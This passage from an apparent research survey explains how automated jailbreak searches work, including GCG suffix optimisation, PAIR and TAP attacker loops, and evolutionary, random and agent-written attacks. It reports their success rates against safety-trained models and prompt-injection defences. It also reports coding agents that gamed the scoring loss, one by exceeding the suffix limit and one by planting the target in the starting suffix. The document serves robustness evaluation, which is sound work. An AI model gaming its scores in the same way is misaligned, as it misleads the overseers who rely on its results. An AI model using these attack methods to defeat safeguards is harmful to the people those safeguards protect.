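On Vicuna, AutoPrompt was already nearly as good as GCG at getting the model to comply. It fell further behind when the model had to produce an exact text, succeeding a quarter of the time on Vicuna and almost never on Llama 2, although it ran the model just as often as GCG. A large part of GCG's success therefore comes from spreading its checks of token replacements over all positions. GBDA had nearly defeated an ordinary text classifier two years earlier, but it failed on Llama 2. Attacking a classifier only requires changing which of a few labels it picks, while producing a target text requires making a whole series of tokens likely.

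GCG is slow because it makes 256,000 exact checks, although checking every possible swap at every step would take 1,250 times as many. Ben-Tov and Sharif timed GCG on a model with 12 billion weights, using a single graphics processor. A widely used version of the program averaged 149 minutes for 500 steps. Their own version took about 60 minutes because they had removed inefficiencies in the code without changing the algorithm.

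### One suffix for many requests

To find a suffix that works for many requests, GCG adds up the losses on each request's target. Suppose the cheese chatbot should refuse both poems and limericks. One swap lowers the loss for the poem by 1.0 but raises the loss for the limerick by 1.4, so the total rises by 0.4. Another swap lowers both losses by 0.3, so the total falls by 0.6. The algorithm keeps the second swap, even though the first was better for the poem alone.

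Zou and colleagues choose the shortlist of candidates using the sum of the requests' gradients, limiting the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates. They got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones. Each candidate must be run separately on each request, so a step with all 25 requests takes 12,800 exact checks instead of 512. The sum can also include gradients from several models, and some suffixes found this way worked on some commercial chatbots.

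On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests that weren't used to optimise it, while suffixes tailored to individual requests succeeded on only 56%. This may be because a suffix for one request can lower the loss in ways specific to its target phrase, whereas a shared suffix has to weaken refusals more generally. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar pattern on a newer model, where most of the attack variants they tried worked on more new requests when they optimised the suffix on ten requests together.

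### Later searches and how they compare

GCG is still in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the same loop as a research tool. Many newer algorithms keep the loop but change how it picks candidates. *TAO-Attack* (2026) addresses a flaw in the shortlist. GCG uses the gradient to score each token, multiplying the distance to it by how well its direction matches the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A distant token can therefore score well even if it lies largely in the wrong direction. If the loss falls fastest due east, a token 3 units east and 4 north scores 3, while a token 2 units east and 0.2 north scores only 2. GCG ranks the first token higher, although most of the movement is to the north. TAO-Attack compares direction first and distance second, so it ranks the second token higher.

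GCG follows a single suffix, so it can use all its computation on a poor start. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) instead runs many short searches and continues only the promising suffixes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* avoids the backward run by estimating the gradient from numbers the forward run has already produced. A backward run is usually estimated to take about as much computation as two forward runs. In a step with 512 exact checks, the backward run is less than 1% of the computation, so avoiding it should help mainly in searches that check far fewer candidates.

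A third family of methods does not use gradients. Some change tokens at random and keep the changes that lower the loss. Others build the suffix from left to right, choosing among tokens to which a language model assigns high probability.

Developers of new algorithms usually claim to beat GCG, but they have tested them on different models, with different targets and amounts of computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif built their software, TROPT, to make the algorithms comparable. It divides every attack into a model, a loss, a search algorithm, and the inputs with their targets, and lets the user replace one part without changing the others. It also records what access each search algorithm needs. GCG and its relatives need to enter tokens and read gradients. Relaxation methods also need gradients, and must be able to feed the model lists of numbers that don't correspond to any token. Gradient-free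 methods need only the loss, and with a suitable loss some of them need only the model's text replies.

In their main comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 algorithms on four open models, with 15 requests and three random starts for each. Each run was limited to about the computation of one original GCG run. They ranked the algorithms by the lowest loss each one reached. PAL, a variant of GCG that checks 128 candidates per step instead of 512, had the best average rank, at about 3. MAC, which mixes earlier gradients into the current one, averaged about 3.5, and GCG about 4.5. Only PAL beat GCG by a statistically significant margin. GBDA, PEZ and the methods that build a suffix from left to right ranked near the bottom. The left-to-right methods make quick progress but then stop improving. Lower loss correlated with more successful jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

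The most surprising result came from RAL, a version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. It averaged about 5, close to GCG. This is probably partly because RAL checks only 32 candidates per step, so it can take about 16 times as many steps as GCG on the same budget. The gradient still helps, since PAL did significantly better than RAL, but how a search uses its exact checks can matter as much. RAL also needs the probability of every token in the target, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide.

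Gradient-free search did worse in a second comparison. *Claudini* (2026), which is mainly about attack algorithms written by AI agents, also tested 33 published methods with equal computation on five models. The target was a sequence of ten random tokens, so no method could benefit from phrases that a model tends to write. GCG ended with an average loss of 4.4, and the best of its published variants with 3.2. AutoPrompt ended with 9.2, and PEZ and GBDA with about 11. The gradient-free methods tested, which did not include RAL, ended with losses between 10.5 and 15.7. Random search may do well only when the target is a phrase the model is already likely to write, as is usual in a jailbreak.

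*Claudini* also shows that relaxation can work. Two relaxation methods from 2024, PGD and ADC, matched GCG with average losses of 4.4 and 4.5. On one small model, ADC reached a loss of 0.3, while GCG stopped at 1.8. The failures of PEZ and GBDA in 2023 were therefore due to those algorithms or their settings, rather than to relaxation in general.

GCG and its variants always work with real text, but they change only one or a few tokens at a time, and each step requires many runs of the model. Relaxation can adjust every position at once, but it spends much of its time on inputs that don't correspond to any real text, and its progress may be lost when those inputs are converted back to real tokens. Gradient-free search can work with less access to the model, but it has to try more swaps because it can't tell in advance which are promising.

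### The opening words as a substitute for the answer

These searches usually target the first few words of a reply, which are only a substitute for what the attacker wants. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with the standard target, "Sure, here is". The model may begin as intended and then give an incomplete or unrealistic answer. The cheese chatbot, for instance, might write "Sure, here is a poem about cheese" and follow it with a single line. The fixed wording also makes the search harder than necessary. If the chatbot would naturally begin a poem with "Ode to a Cheddar", the search still has to find an input that makes it say "Sure" first.

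The researchers therefore choose a target opening to suit the model. A good opening is one to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, and which leads it to give a full answer when the researchers place it at the start of the reply. The search can also aim at several openings at once. Changing only the targets raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%, by a measure meant to exclude poor answers, so much of that model's apparent resistance to GCG had come from a badly chosen target.

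Ben-Tov and Sharif reached a similar conclusion when they tried eight published improvements one at a time on a 2025 Google model. They measured how well each suffix worked on 100 new requests. Changing the loss function did not consistently improve the results. The median score rose by more than half when they replaced the standard target with the opening of a real answer, taken from a copy of the model that had been modified not to refuse.

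The highest scores came from placing the suffix inside a long, human-written template. The template scored 72% even with meaningless filler in place of the suffix, while the filler alone scored 2%. When the researchers optimised for one request at a time, the search added at most about 6 points to the template's own score. A study that reports only the combined score can easily overstate how much the search contributed.

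A more radical solution is to stop using a target text. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) has the model write several replies to each candidate input and a judge score them. The search then changes the input to make high-scoring replies more likely, whatever their wording. In the cheese example, any poem about cheese would count as a success, but "Sure" followed by an apology would not. A model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will rarely produce a high-scoring reply, so the search will usually have none to make more likely. To address this, the published version includes replies chosen in other ways alongside a random one. According to *Claudini*, it also needs about four times as many model runs per step as a search that selects candidates by the loss on a target text.

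### How close these searches come to the worst case

Searches with weight access are the nearest thing researchers have to a worst-case test. A successful search proves that a working input exists, because anyone can run the model on it to check, but a failure depends heavily on the search method. In 2023 tests on Llama 2, PEZ found no inputs that made the model write any of 100 exact texts, while AutoPrompt found inputs for 3 of them and GCG for 57, all with the same number of steps. The success rate from such a test is best read as a minimum, which a better algorithm or a better target may raise.

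The same rate may be too high for a user with query-only access, because that user can't run this search directly and a filter for unreadable text may block the suffix before it reaches the model. Developers always hold the weights of their own models, so they can run this kind of test even on a model that nobody else can inspect. Their main obstacle is time, since testing 1,000 requests separately at an hour per suffix takes about six weeks on one processor. An attacker who wants a single suffix for many requests has to run the search only once.

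## Tests of the search algorithms themselves

When a search finds no adversarial input, either the model is robust or the search is too weak. Repeating the same search can't show which is true, because the success rate would be near zero either way. Researchers can learn more by running the search on a case they already know has a solution.

### Tests with a guaranteed solution

Carlini and colleagues faced this problem in June 2023, a few weeks before GCG appeared. They used GBDA and ARCA to try to make chatbots produce rude words. ARCA swaps real tokens, and they considered it stronger than HotFlip. Each test began with an ordinary conversation, to which the attacker could add 30 tokens. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the target, which was one to three tokens long.

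ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had neither chat nor safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had both. GBDA succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna. The low rates on Vicuna don't by themselves show that its safety training was effective, because ARCA sometimes did just as badly without any safety training to overcome. On LLaMA, a model that was trained to chat but not to refuse, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question, but only 2% when they came before it.

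The researchers then used brute force to build test cases that were certain to have a solution. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded the next token GPT-2 produced. Some passages are almost always followed by the same token, as "Barack" is by "Obama". But if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket instead. The closing bracket then becomes the target, and the search has to find text to put in front of "Barack" that produces it, which can differ from the text the researchers found.

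The targets had a probability of about one in a million, and the search could change 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. If one sequence in a million works, 256,000 random guesses, the number of candidates in a standard GCG run, would include a working one about 23% of the time. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With twice as many tokens, they solved 14.6% and 6.2%. Even with ten times as many, which gives the search far more possible solutions, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

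Every failure in these tests was the fault of the search. Carlini and colleagues say that both methods largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and that controlling a reply from a distance is much harder. They tested only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models takes too much computation, but they expected a search that failed on GPT-2 to do no better on a model with safety training. The tests show that ARCA and GBDA would probably have missed any adversarial inputs Vicuna had, so their low success rates on Vicuna were almost no evidence of robustness. The tests don't show that Vicuna had such inputs.

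### The same language model attacked through images

Some chatbots also accept pictures. A separate network turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes much like the lists for tokens. An attacker can follow the gradient from the reply back to the pixels and change them gradually. The result is already a valid picture, so the attacker avoids the conversion to tokens that makes many relaxation methods fail.

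Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels for up to 500 steps. They put no effective limit on how far the picture could change, but small changes were enough. The attack succeeded every time on all four versions of the picture-reading chatbots they tested. One of them, Mini GPT-4, contained Vicuna with its weights unchanged. Text searches had made Vicuna produce the target in at most 8% of tests, while pictures did so in 100%. The amount of change needed depended on the chatbot's design, with LLaVA, also based on Vicuna, needing between a fifth and a third as much as the others.

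The comparison suggests that safety training had not made Vicuna robust, and that the text searches had failed because tokens are hard to search over. It doesn't prove this, because an image can give the model lists of numbers that no text could produce. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text search might make models with safety training produce harmful output. They based this on the success of the image attacks and the failure of the text searches on cases with known solutions.

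The conjecture held up within weeks. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, published GCG, which found working suffixes for almost every request on Vicuna. The two studies set different tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. But GBDA failed in both, and GCG succeeded on a model where GBDA had failed.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks as giving a lower bound on a model's vulnerability and certificates as giving an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that covers a stated set of inputs. Suppose a tester has 100 ways of asking the cheese chatbot for a poem. A search finds 20-token suffixes that work for 47 of them, and a certificate proves that no 20-token suffix can work for 30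 others. The number of requests with a working 20-token suffix is then between 47 and 70. Without the certificate, it could be as high as 100.

Researchers can prove that some image models withstand small changes to their inputs, but most of the methods don't scale to large models, and there is a wide gap between the robustness they prove and the upper limit set by successful attacks. Language models are larger still, and the space of possible texts is harder to reason about, so testers usually have only the upper limit from attacks.

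Image researchers could also check an attack by removing all limits on how much it could change the picture. A working attack then had to succeed, because it could replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, so an attack that still failed had a fault. Jailbreak searches usually have no such limit, because the attacker may already write anything. Schwinn and colleagues note that even unconstrained attacks fail on some language models unless people put in considerable manual effort. Testers therefore can't tell from a failure whether the attack has a fault, which makes cases with known solutions more valuable.

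Human attackers provide another check on search algorithms. In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues in *Position*, pointed out that people were still better than algorithms at finding jailbreaks. If a person breaks a model that a search couldn't, the search's low success rate made the model look more robust than it was. But the search may not have missed a solution within its own rules, because people write long scenarios and spread requests over several turns, while a typical search may change only 20 tokens.

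Rando and colleagues go further and call searches over text "close to random search". Later comparisons only partly support this, since search without a gradient can nearly match GCG on jailbreaks but does far worse when the target is a string of random tokens. Even with the gradient, text searches are much less reliable than those used on images.

### Search algorithms written by AI agents

Researchers have improved GCG one part at a time. *Breadth Beats Depth* lists published variants that change the target, the starting suffix, how tokens are updated or where the added tokens go. *Claudini* (March 2026, since updated) gave this work to Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent that could submit jobs to a computing cluster.

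The agent began with the code and results of earlier attacks and a program that scored any new algorithm by its average loss on a few training targets. In each round it read the existing code and results, proposed a new variant, wrote it in Python, ran it, and used the score to decide what to try next. The loop could run without people, though the researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or started to cheat. The agent wrote algorithms that search for adversarial inputs, rather than the inputs themselves, and the researchers then tested these algorithms on targets the agent had never seen.

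*AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which an agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps or reverts each edit according to its score. Its agent also receives the judges' reasons and a breakdown of which techniques worked, while *Claudini* relies mainly on the loss.

In the main *Claudini* experiment, the target was 10 random tokens from the vocabulary. The algorithm could choose all 15 tokens of the suffix, and the prompt contained no request or other text. With a random target, an algorithm gets no help from phrases the model tends to write or from tricks for suppressing refusals, so the loss measures only how well it searches. The researchers also removed most of the components that earlier methods used specifically for jailbreaking. A method that ranks low in this test may therefore still be good at jailbreaking.

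These targets should also allow a loss close to zero, because a fifteen-token input has room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. No method found such an input, so the remaining loss shows how far each search fell short.

Each run was limited to 10^17 arithmetic operations. On a model with 7 billion weights, that is enough for about 290,000 exact checks of a 15-token suffix and its target, slightly more than in one original GCG run. The agent made 100 attempts, working on three models in turn, with five targets for each. The researchers compared its algorithms with 33 earlier methods. They also used Optuna to tune 25 of these methods. Optuna is a program that tries different settings and uses the results to choose the next ones. The researchers ran 100 Optuna trials per method, or 2,500 in total.

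Optuna's best loss was 1.41, with a GCG variant called I-GCG. The agent beat this on its sixth attempt, and its 82nd algorithm reached 0.12. These losses are averages per target token. At 1.41, the model gives each target token a probability of about 24%, and the chance of producing all ten is less than one in a million. At 0.12, it gives each token about 89%, and the chance of producing all ten is about 30%.

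That comparison uses one model, Qwen 2.5, and the same targets that the agent and Optuna had used to improve their algorithms. The table gives average losses on new targets. The agent had developed its algorithms on the first three models but not on the last two.

| Algorithm | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
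| GCG, tuned by Optuna | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best earlier method, untuned | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| The agent's 82nd algorithm | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Averaged over the five models, the agent's algorithm is about a quarter better than the best tuned method. On Llama 2 it did worse than plain GCG, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 attempts on that model. On Gemma 2, untuned ADC, a relaxation method, beat the agent's algorithm. A tester who wants a good estimate of the worst case should therefore run several algorithms.

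Tuning GCG lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost the same as the best of the untuned methods published since. A new method can therefore look like an advance because its settings were chosen carefully while GCG's were left at their defaults. Tuning can also make a method worse, as when the settings Optuna chose for ADC on Qwen raised ADC's average loss over the five models from 4.47 to 6.03.

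### Where the gains came from

The agent's best algorithms mostly combined existing techniques. The 82nd algorithm is based on ADC, which adjusts a probability for every token at each position and gradually forces each position towards a single token. The agent added a technique from a GCG variant to weaken the part of the gradient that passes through certain layers of the network. On new Qwen targets, tuning reduced ADC's loss from 8.62 to 5.24, while an early version of the combination reached 0.63.

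The library of earlier methods was essential. An agent that started with only GCG reached a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 for the agent that had the whole library, and did worse than Optuna's best result from tuning published methods. Another agent, running Kimi K2.6 with access to the library, independently arrived at the same combination of ADC and gradient scaling, with different settings. It reached a loss of 0.28 on the training targets and 0.24 on new ones.

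Most of the versions Claude wrote differed from an earlier one only in their settings, and several of its structural changes failed badly, with losses above 10. According to the *Claudini* researchers, Claude's main new ideas were ways to help a run that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random. The best version with this feature reached a loss of 0.37 on the training targets, which didn't beat the simpler combination. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suggest that their setup may be part of the reason, because it made the agent run a complete attack each time, whereas a person would also examine intermediate results and investigate why an attack failed.

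Agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. In one run, after about 95 attempts, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying many random starting points to find a lucky one, and starting each search from the previous search's best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes didn't help on new targets. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that the suffix was longer than the target, so it put the target into the starting suffix. This reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any agent. Testing on new targets couldn't reveal the shortcut, because it works for any target that fits in the suffix. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison. When they later tried it in a prompt-injection attack, it did worse than the best tuned earlier method.

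### Robustness figures go out of date

The other agent-written algorithms did carry over to prompt injection. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion weights to ignore instructions in untrusted documents. In their test, a document contains an instruction to print "Hacked", and the attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word. At least one of six fixed attacks worked on 0.5% of 208 documents, while GCG, run once per document, worked on 47.1%. In *Claudini*, which used 50 documents, the best of the tuned earlier methods worked on 82% and the best agent-written algorithms worked on 100%.

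More computation probably doesn't explain the rise from 47.1% to 100%. *Claudini* allowed 10^18 operations per document. A full GCG run of 256,000 checks on a model this size would need about 3.6 × 10^18 operations if each input had 100 tokens, although Chen and colleagues stopped a run once it succeeded. *Claudini* also stored the model's weights at lower precision and fed the suffixes to the model as tokens, not as text, and either difference may have contributed. Some suffixes turn into different tokens when converted to text and back, so an attacker who can only plant text in a document might succeed less often.

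The agent-written algorithms had not been developed for this model or for prompt injection. The defence would have seemed nearly perfect from the 0.5% alone, and from the 47.1% it would have seemed to stop about half of optimised attacks. Both figures are accurate for the attacks that produced them, but neither was close to the worst case. The 100% applies only to this one task, and since no search can score higher, the task can't measure a stronger one.

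The choice of search also mattered in earlier tests of SecAlign, the defence that Meta-SecAlign builds on. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that an attack designed around the model's architecture succeeded more often than GCG with the same budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) objects that researchers who do test their defences with a search usually use a generic one such as GCG and don't adapt it to the defence. A low success rate for GCG in such a test shows only that the defence withstands GCG with those settings and that budget.

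*Claudini* calls for attacks developed by agents to become the minimum test for any new defence, and for anyone who proposes a new attack to tune older attacks before comparing them with it. Cost is not a large obstacle, since the agents ran on standard subscriptions priced between $20 and $200 and each run used five graphics processors to test its algorithms. Agent-written algorithms also outperformed earlier ones in the separate safeguard-model experiment.

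## Experiments that only send prompts and read replies

An attacker with query-only access to a chatbot can't compute a gradient, but can still run a program that sends a prompt, reads the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. Some of these programs find a jailbreak in fewer than 20 queries, while a standard GCG run checks 256,000 candidates. Many also produce prompts that a person can read.

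### The search loop

Almost all of these searches repeat four steps.

1. The program proposes one or more candidate prompts.
2. It sends them to the target model and scores the replies.
3. It selects the candidates with the best scores.
4. It updates the material from which it will make the next candidates.

Suppose a developer has trained a weather assistant never to mention fruit, and a tester wants a weather report that mentions a mango. The tester's program can add one instruction to the request for a report. A judge, here another language model, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how close it comes to mentioning a mango. Three rounds might go like this, with invented scores.

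| Round | Added instruction | What the report mentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write it in verse | Only the weather | 0 |
| 1 | Write it for children | Boots and umbrellas | 1 |
| 1 | Write it for farmers | Crops | 3 |
| 2 | Write it for dairy farmers | Grass | 2 |
| 2 | Write it for farmers in spring | Blossom | 5 |
| 2 | Write it for farmers with orchards | Ripening trees | 6 |
| 3 | Write it for farmers with orchards, in verse | Golden branches | 5 |
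| 3 | Write it for farmers with orchards in Norway | Frost on the trees | 6 |
| 3 | Write it for farmers with orchards in southern India | A dry morning for picking mangoes | 10 |

The program built the second round on "for farmers" and the third on "for farmers with orchards", and it succeeded after nine queries. If the judge had checked only for the word "mango", the first six replies would all have scored 0, and the program could not have ranked the farmers prompt above the verse prompt. A graded score measures partial progress, as the loss does in a gradient search.

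Methods differ at each step. Candidates may come from random changes or from a language model. The score may come from the target's token probabilities, if the service provides them, or from a judge. Some programs keep only the best candidate, and others keep a pool. The update may change a piece of text, the conversation an attacking model sees, or that model's weights.

Feedback makes each query more useful. In an OpenAI test reported in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a model that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than the same model making the same number of independent attempts.

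### Random search

The simplest method, best-of-N, makes random variations of a prompt and sends them until one works. It needs only a judge to recognise success. Random search adds a selection step. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) started with a 25-token suffix and repeatedly changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. They kept each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". They allowed up to 10,000 steps, and the resulting suffixes were unreadable.

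The researchers reported a 100% success rate on a set of 50 requests for every model they attacked this way, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. However, they placed the suffix inside a long hand-written template, and on GPT-3.5 the template succeeded every time without any search. The search also needs token probabilities, which Anthropic's Claude models didn't provide, so the researchers had to attack those models in other ways.

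A year later, Zhang, Ding and colleagues found a way to run a similar search using only text replies (*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, 2025). They first asked the target model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that, for example, a picture showed a dog. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to show whether a small change had helped. The model did much better when they gave it two versions of an input and asked which came closer to the goal. In the mango example, the program would show the assistant two instructions and ask which was more likely to lead to a report that mentions a mango.

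The researchers checked these comparisons on an open model whose true scores they could read. When the model wrongly chose the new version, the two versions had nearly equal scores, so the mistake did little damage. More often, it wrongly rejected a better version, which only slowed the search. The method needed between 5 and 450 queries on average across attacks through pictures, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

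Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare inputs more accurately. Their picture attacks support this for the Qwen2.5-VL family, where the success rate rose from 5% on the smallest version to 47% on the largest. But two sizes of Llama differed by only 2 percentage points, and the attack worked on 46% of pictures with Claude Haiku 3.5 but 26% with the more capable Claude Opus 4.

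Another approach combines a gradient search on an open model with a few replies from a closed one. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) used 10 replies from GPT-3.5 to guide such a search and got harmful answers to all five test requests. Three of those requests had worked without a suffix, and none of the suffixes worked on GPT-4.

### Evolutionary search

Random search works on one text, so it can get stuck when no small change improves that text. An evolutionary search keeps a population of texts. In each round it makes new texts by changing the best ones (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover), then discards the weakest. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) traces these attacks from ordinary genetic algorithms to versions in which a language model proposes the changes.

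*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that groups similar prompts into "species" and uses the species when choosing parents for new prompts, so one successful idea doesn't crowd out the rest. A moderation program scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the search cuts the score by 15% if the reply is a refusal. The search stops after a fixed number of evaluations.

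*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows how much the feedback contributes, using harmless questions. The target was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of possible answers instead of writing text. One question was whether an email mentions a machine-learning course. The researchers added a short suffix to the email to try to change a correct "yes" to "no". The suffix could not contain words such as "course", so the right answer stayed the same. Fixed injections, including direct orders to answer "no", changed none of the correct answers in 10,240 tests.

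In each round, the search kept the 16 best suffixes and made 64 new ones from them by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing words. On nine other collections of texts, it changed 58 of 180 correct and confident answers. Each search used up to 2,000 queries. On emails, that many queries took about two minutes and cost about 10 cents. Most of the suffixes were ordinary words in an odd order.

Liu and colleagues also compared three search methods on three of the emails, with 1,500 queries each. Random edits without feedback never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 7%. A search that kept only the best suffix changed the answer on one email and reached 25% and 26% on the other two. The evolutionary search changed the answer on the same email and reached 48% on both others. Three emails are too few to show that keeping a population of suffixes is better than keeping one, but both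 searches did far better than random edits.

The same program can look for a universal suffix by ranking candidates on their average score across ten documents. One suffix per collection changed the answers on 43% of 264 new documents without further search. That was higher than the 32% for separate searches, but the universal search could use up to 50,000 queries.

When a language model proposes the changes, the search can alter the meaning of a prompt instead of single words. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write invented conversations that lead up to a request. A judge scored the target's replies from 0 to 5, and the program gave the model earlier conversations as examples, grouped by score. It chose group i with probability:

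0.9 × exp(s_i/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) + 0.1/K

Here s_i is the group's score after rescaling, K is the number of groups, and τ is a number that starts at 0.1 and falls as the search goes on. With two groups whose rescaled scores are 1.0 and 0.8, the program chooses the better group 84% of the time at the start and 93% of the time when τ has fallen to 0.05. The last term gives the weaker group at least a 5% chance throughout the search, in case it contains an idea that may prove useful later.

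The search got nearly complete harmful answers to all 50 requests from three open models and to 90% of them from a fourth, gpt-oss-120B. A human-designed conversational attack that did not use search reached 56% on that model. The researchers then sent the 40 most harmful conversations, unchanged, to closed models. These conversations worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7, so an attack's success on one model can be a poor guide to its success on another.

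The details of the evolutionary algorithm may matter less than the model that proposes the changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes tests of two such algorithms, one far simpler than the other, and the researchers doubt that the choice between them has much effect.

### Language models that revise their prompts

A person who gets a refusal will usually guess what caused it and rephrase the request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) automated this with a method called PAIR. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, then writes a new prompt and must explain how it improves on the last. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones.

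PAIR ran 30 such conversations for each request, with at most three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. It relied more on trying many openings than on long refinement. On 100 requests, it succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 and at most 3% on two early Claude models. Its successful attacks on Vicuna took 10 queries on average.

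*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) improved on PAIR with a method called TAP. At each step, the attacker writes several versions of a prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards those it rates as unlikely to work before any are sent to the target. The target replies to the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and only the prompts with the highest-scoring replies go on to the next step.

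The researchers removed one change at a time to measure what each contributed. Writing only one new version per step cut the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Keeping weak prompts instead of discarding them nearly doubled the number of queries, while the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and about 38 queries for PAIR.

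These results are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models vary in their resistance. In tests from 2026, PAIR with its usual small budget succeeded on 57% of requests to Qwen 2.5 and 20% of requests to Llama 3.

### What readable prompts mean for a defender

A simple filter can block many GCG suffixes by measuring their perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. PAIR and TAP generate prompts in ordinary sentences, so a threshold low enough to block them would also block prompts from legitimate users.

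A search can also aim directly for natural text. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates on open models with prompts that stay fluent throughout the search, although its method uses token probabilities. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) describes a component that makes the prompts from existing query-only searches more natural.

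When an adversarial prompt is readable, the defender can often see what misled the model. If a weather assistant mentions mangoes whenever its reader owns an orchard, the developer can write other examples of the same trick and train the model on them. An unreadable suffix gives the developer much less information for writing such examples. Query-only attacks also leave a record with the company that runs the model. OpenAI suspended one research group's account during early experiments, although the group had been given access for this kind of testing.

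### Attackers that learn from earlier attacks

PAIR's attacker starts over with each request, so it loses any information about the target's refusals from 90 earlier replies. Training the attacker stores some of that information in its weights. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and the training program changes the attacker's weights to make prompts that get high-scoring replies more likely.

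Training an attacker may take many queries, but each later attack takes few. Suppose a search needs 500 queries per request, while a trained attacker needs 30,000 queries for training and then 20 per request. From the 63rd request onward, the trained attacker has used fewer queries in total. After 1,000 requests, it has used 50,000 queries and the search has used 500,000.

This saving depends on whether the training carries over to new requests. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that it can, even for kinds of goal absent from the training. The choice of training target also matters. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that attackers with 7 to 14 billion weights produced attacks that worked better on unfamiliar models when trained against a fairly strong model, GPT-4.1.

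Training an attacker doesn't always make it much more effective. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacker to make small edits to a prompt. The attacker used fewer queries than PAIR and stayed much closer to the original meaning, with similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 compared with PAIR's 0.44 to 0.60. But according to a judge not used in training, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy after the attack was 84.0% with the trained attacker and 84.4% with the untrained one.

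An attacker can also train a generative model on suffixes that gradient searches have already found, as *SALSA* (2026) proposes. The model can then produce new suffixes without the hundreds of model runs that each search would need. This approach assumes that successful suffixes have enough in common for a model to learn from. The generative model gets no feedback from the target during training.

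A diffusion-model attacker from June 2026 does use such feedback. Most language models write from left to right, but this one starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, using the text on both sides. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, chose this kind of model because it can work from the request alone, without the written attack instructions that PAIR needs. It writes 32-token prompts, and a judge scores the target's replies. The training program then pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones and makes the attacker more likely to write the high-scoring ones. The improved attacker writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats. Many of its early prompts drew incoherent replies, but these had largely disappeared by the sixth cycle.

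The researchers trained the attacker on 60 requests for each target and tested it on 40 others. They gave most methods 512 replies from the target per request. The table shows success rates in percent on the 40 test requests for Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, and a version of Llama 3 with a defence called Circuit Breakers.

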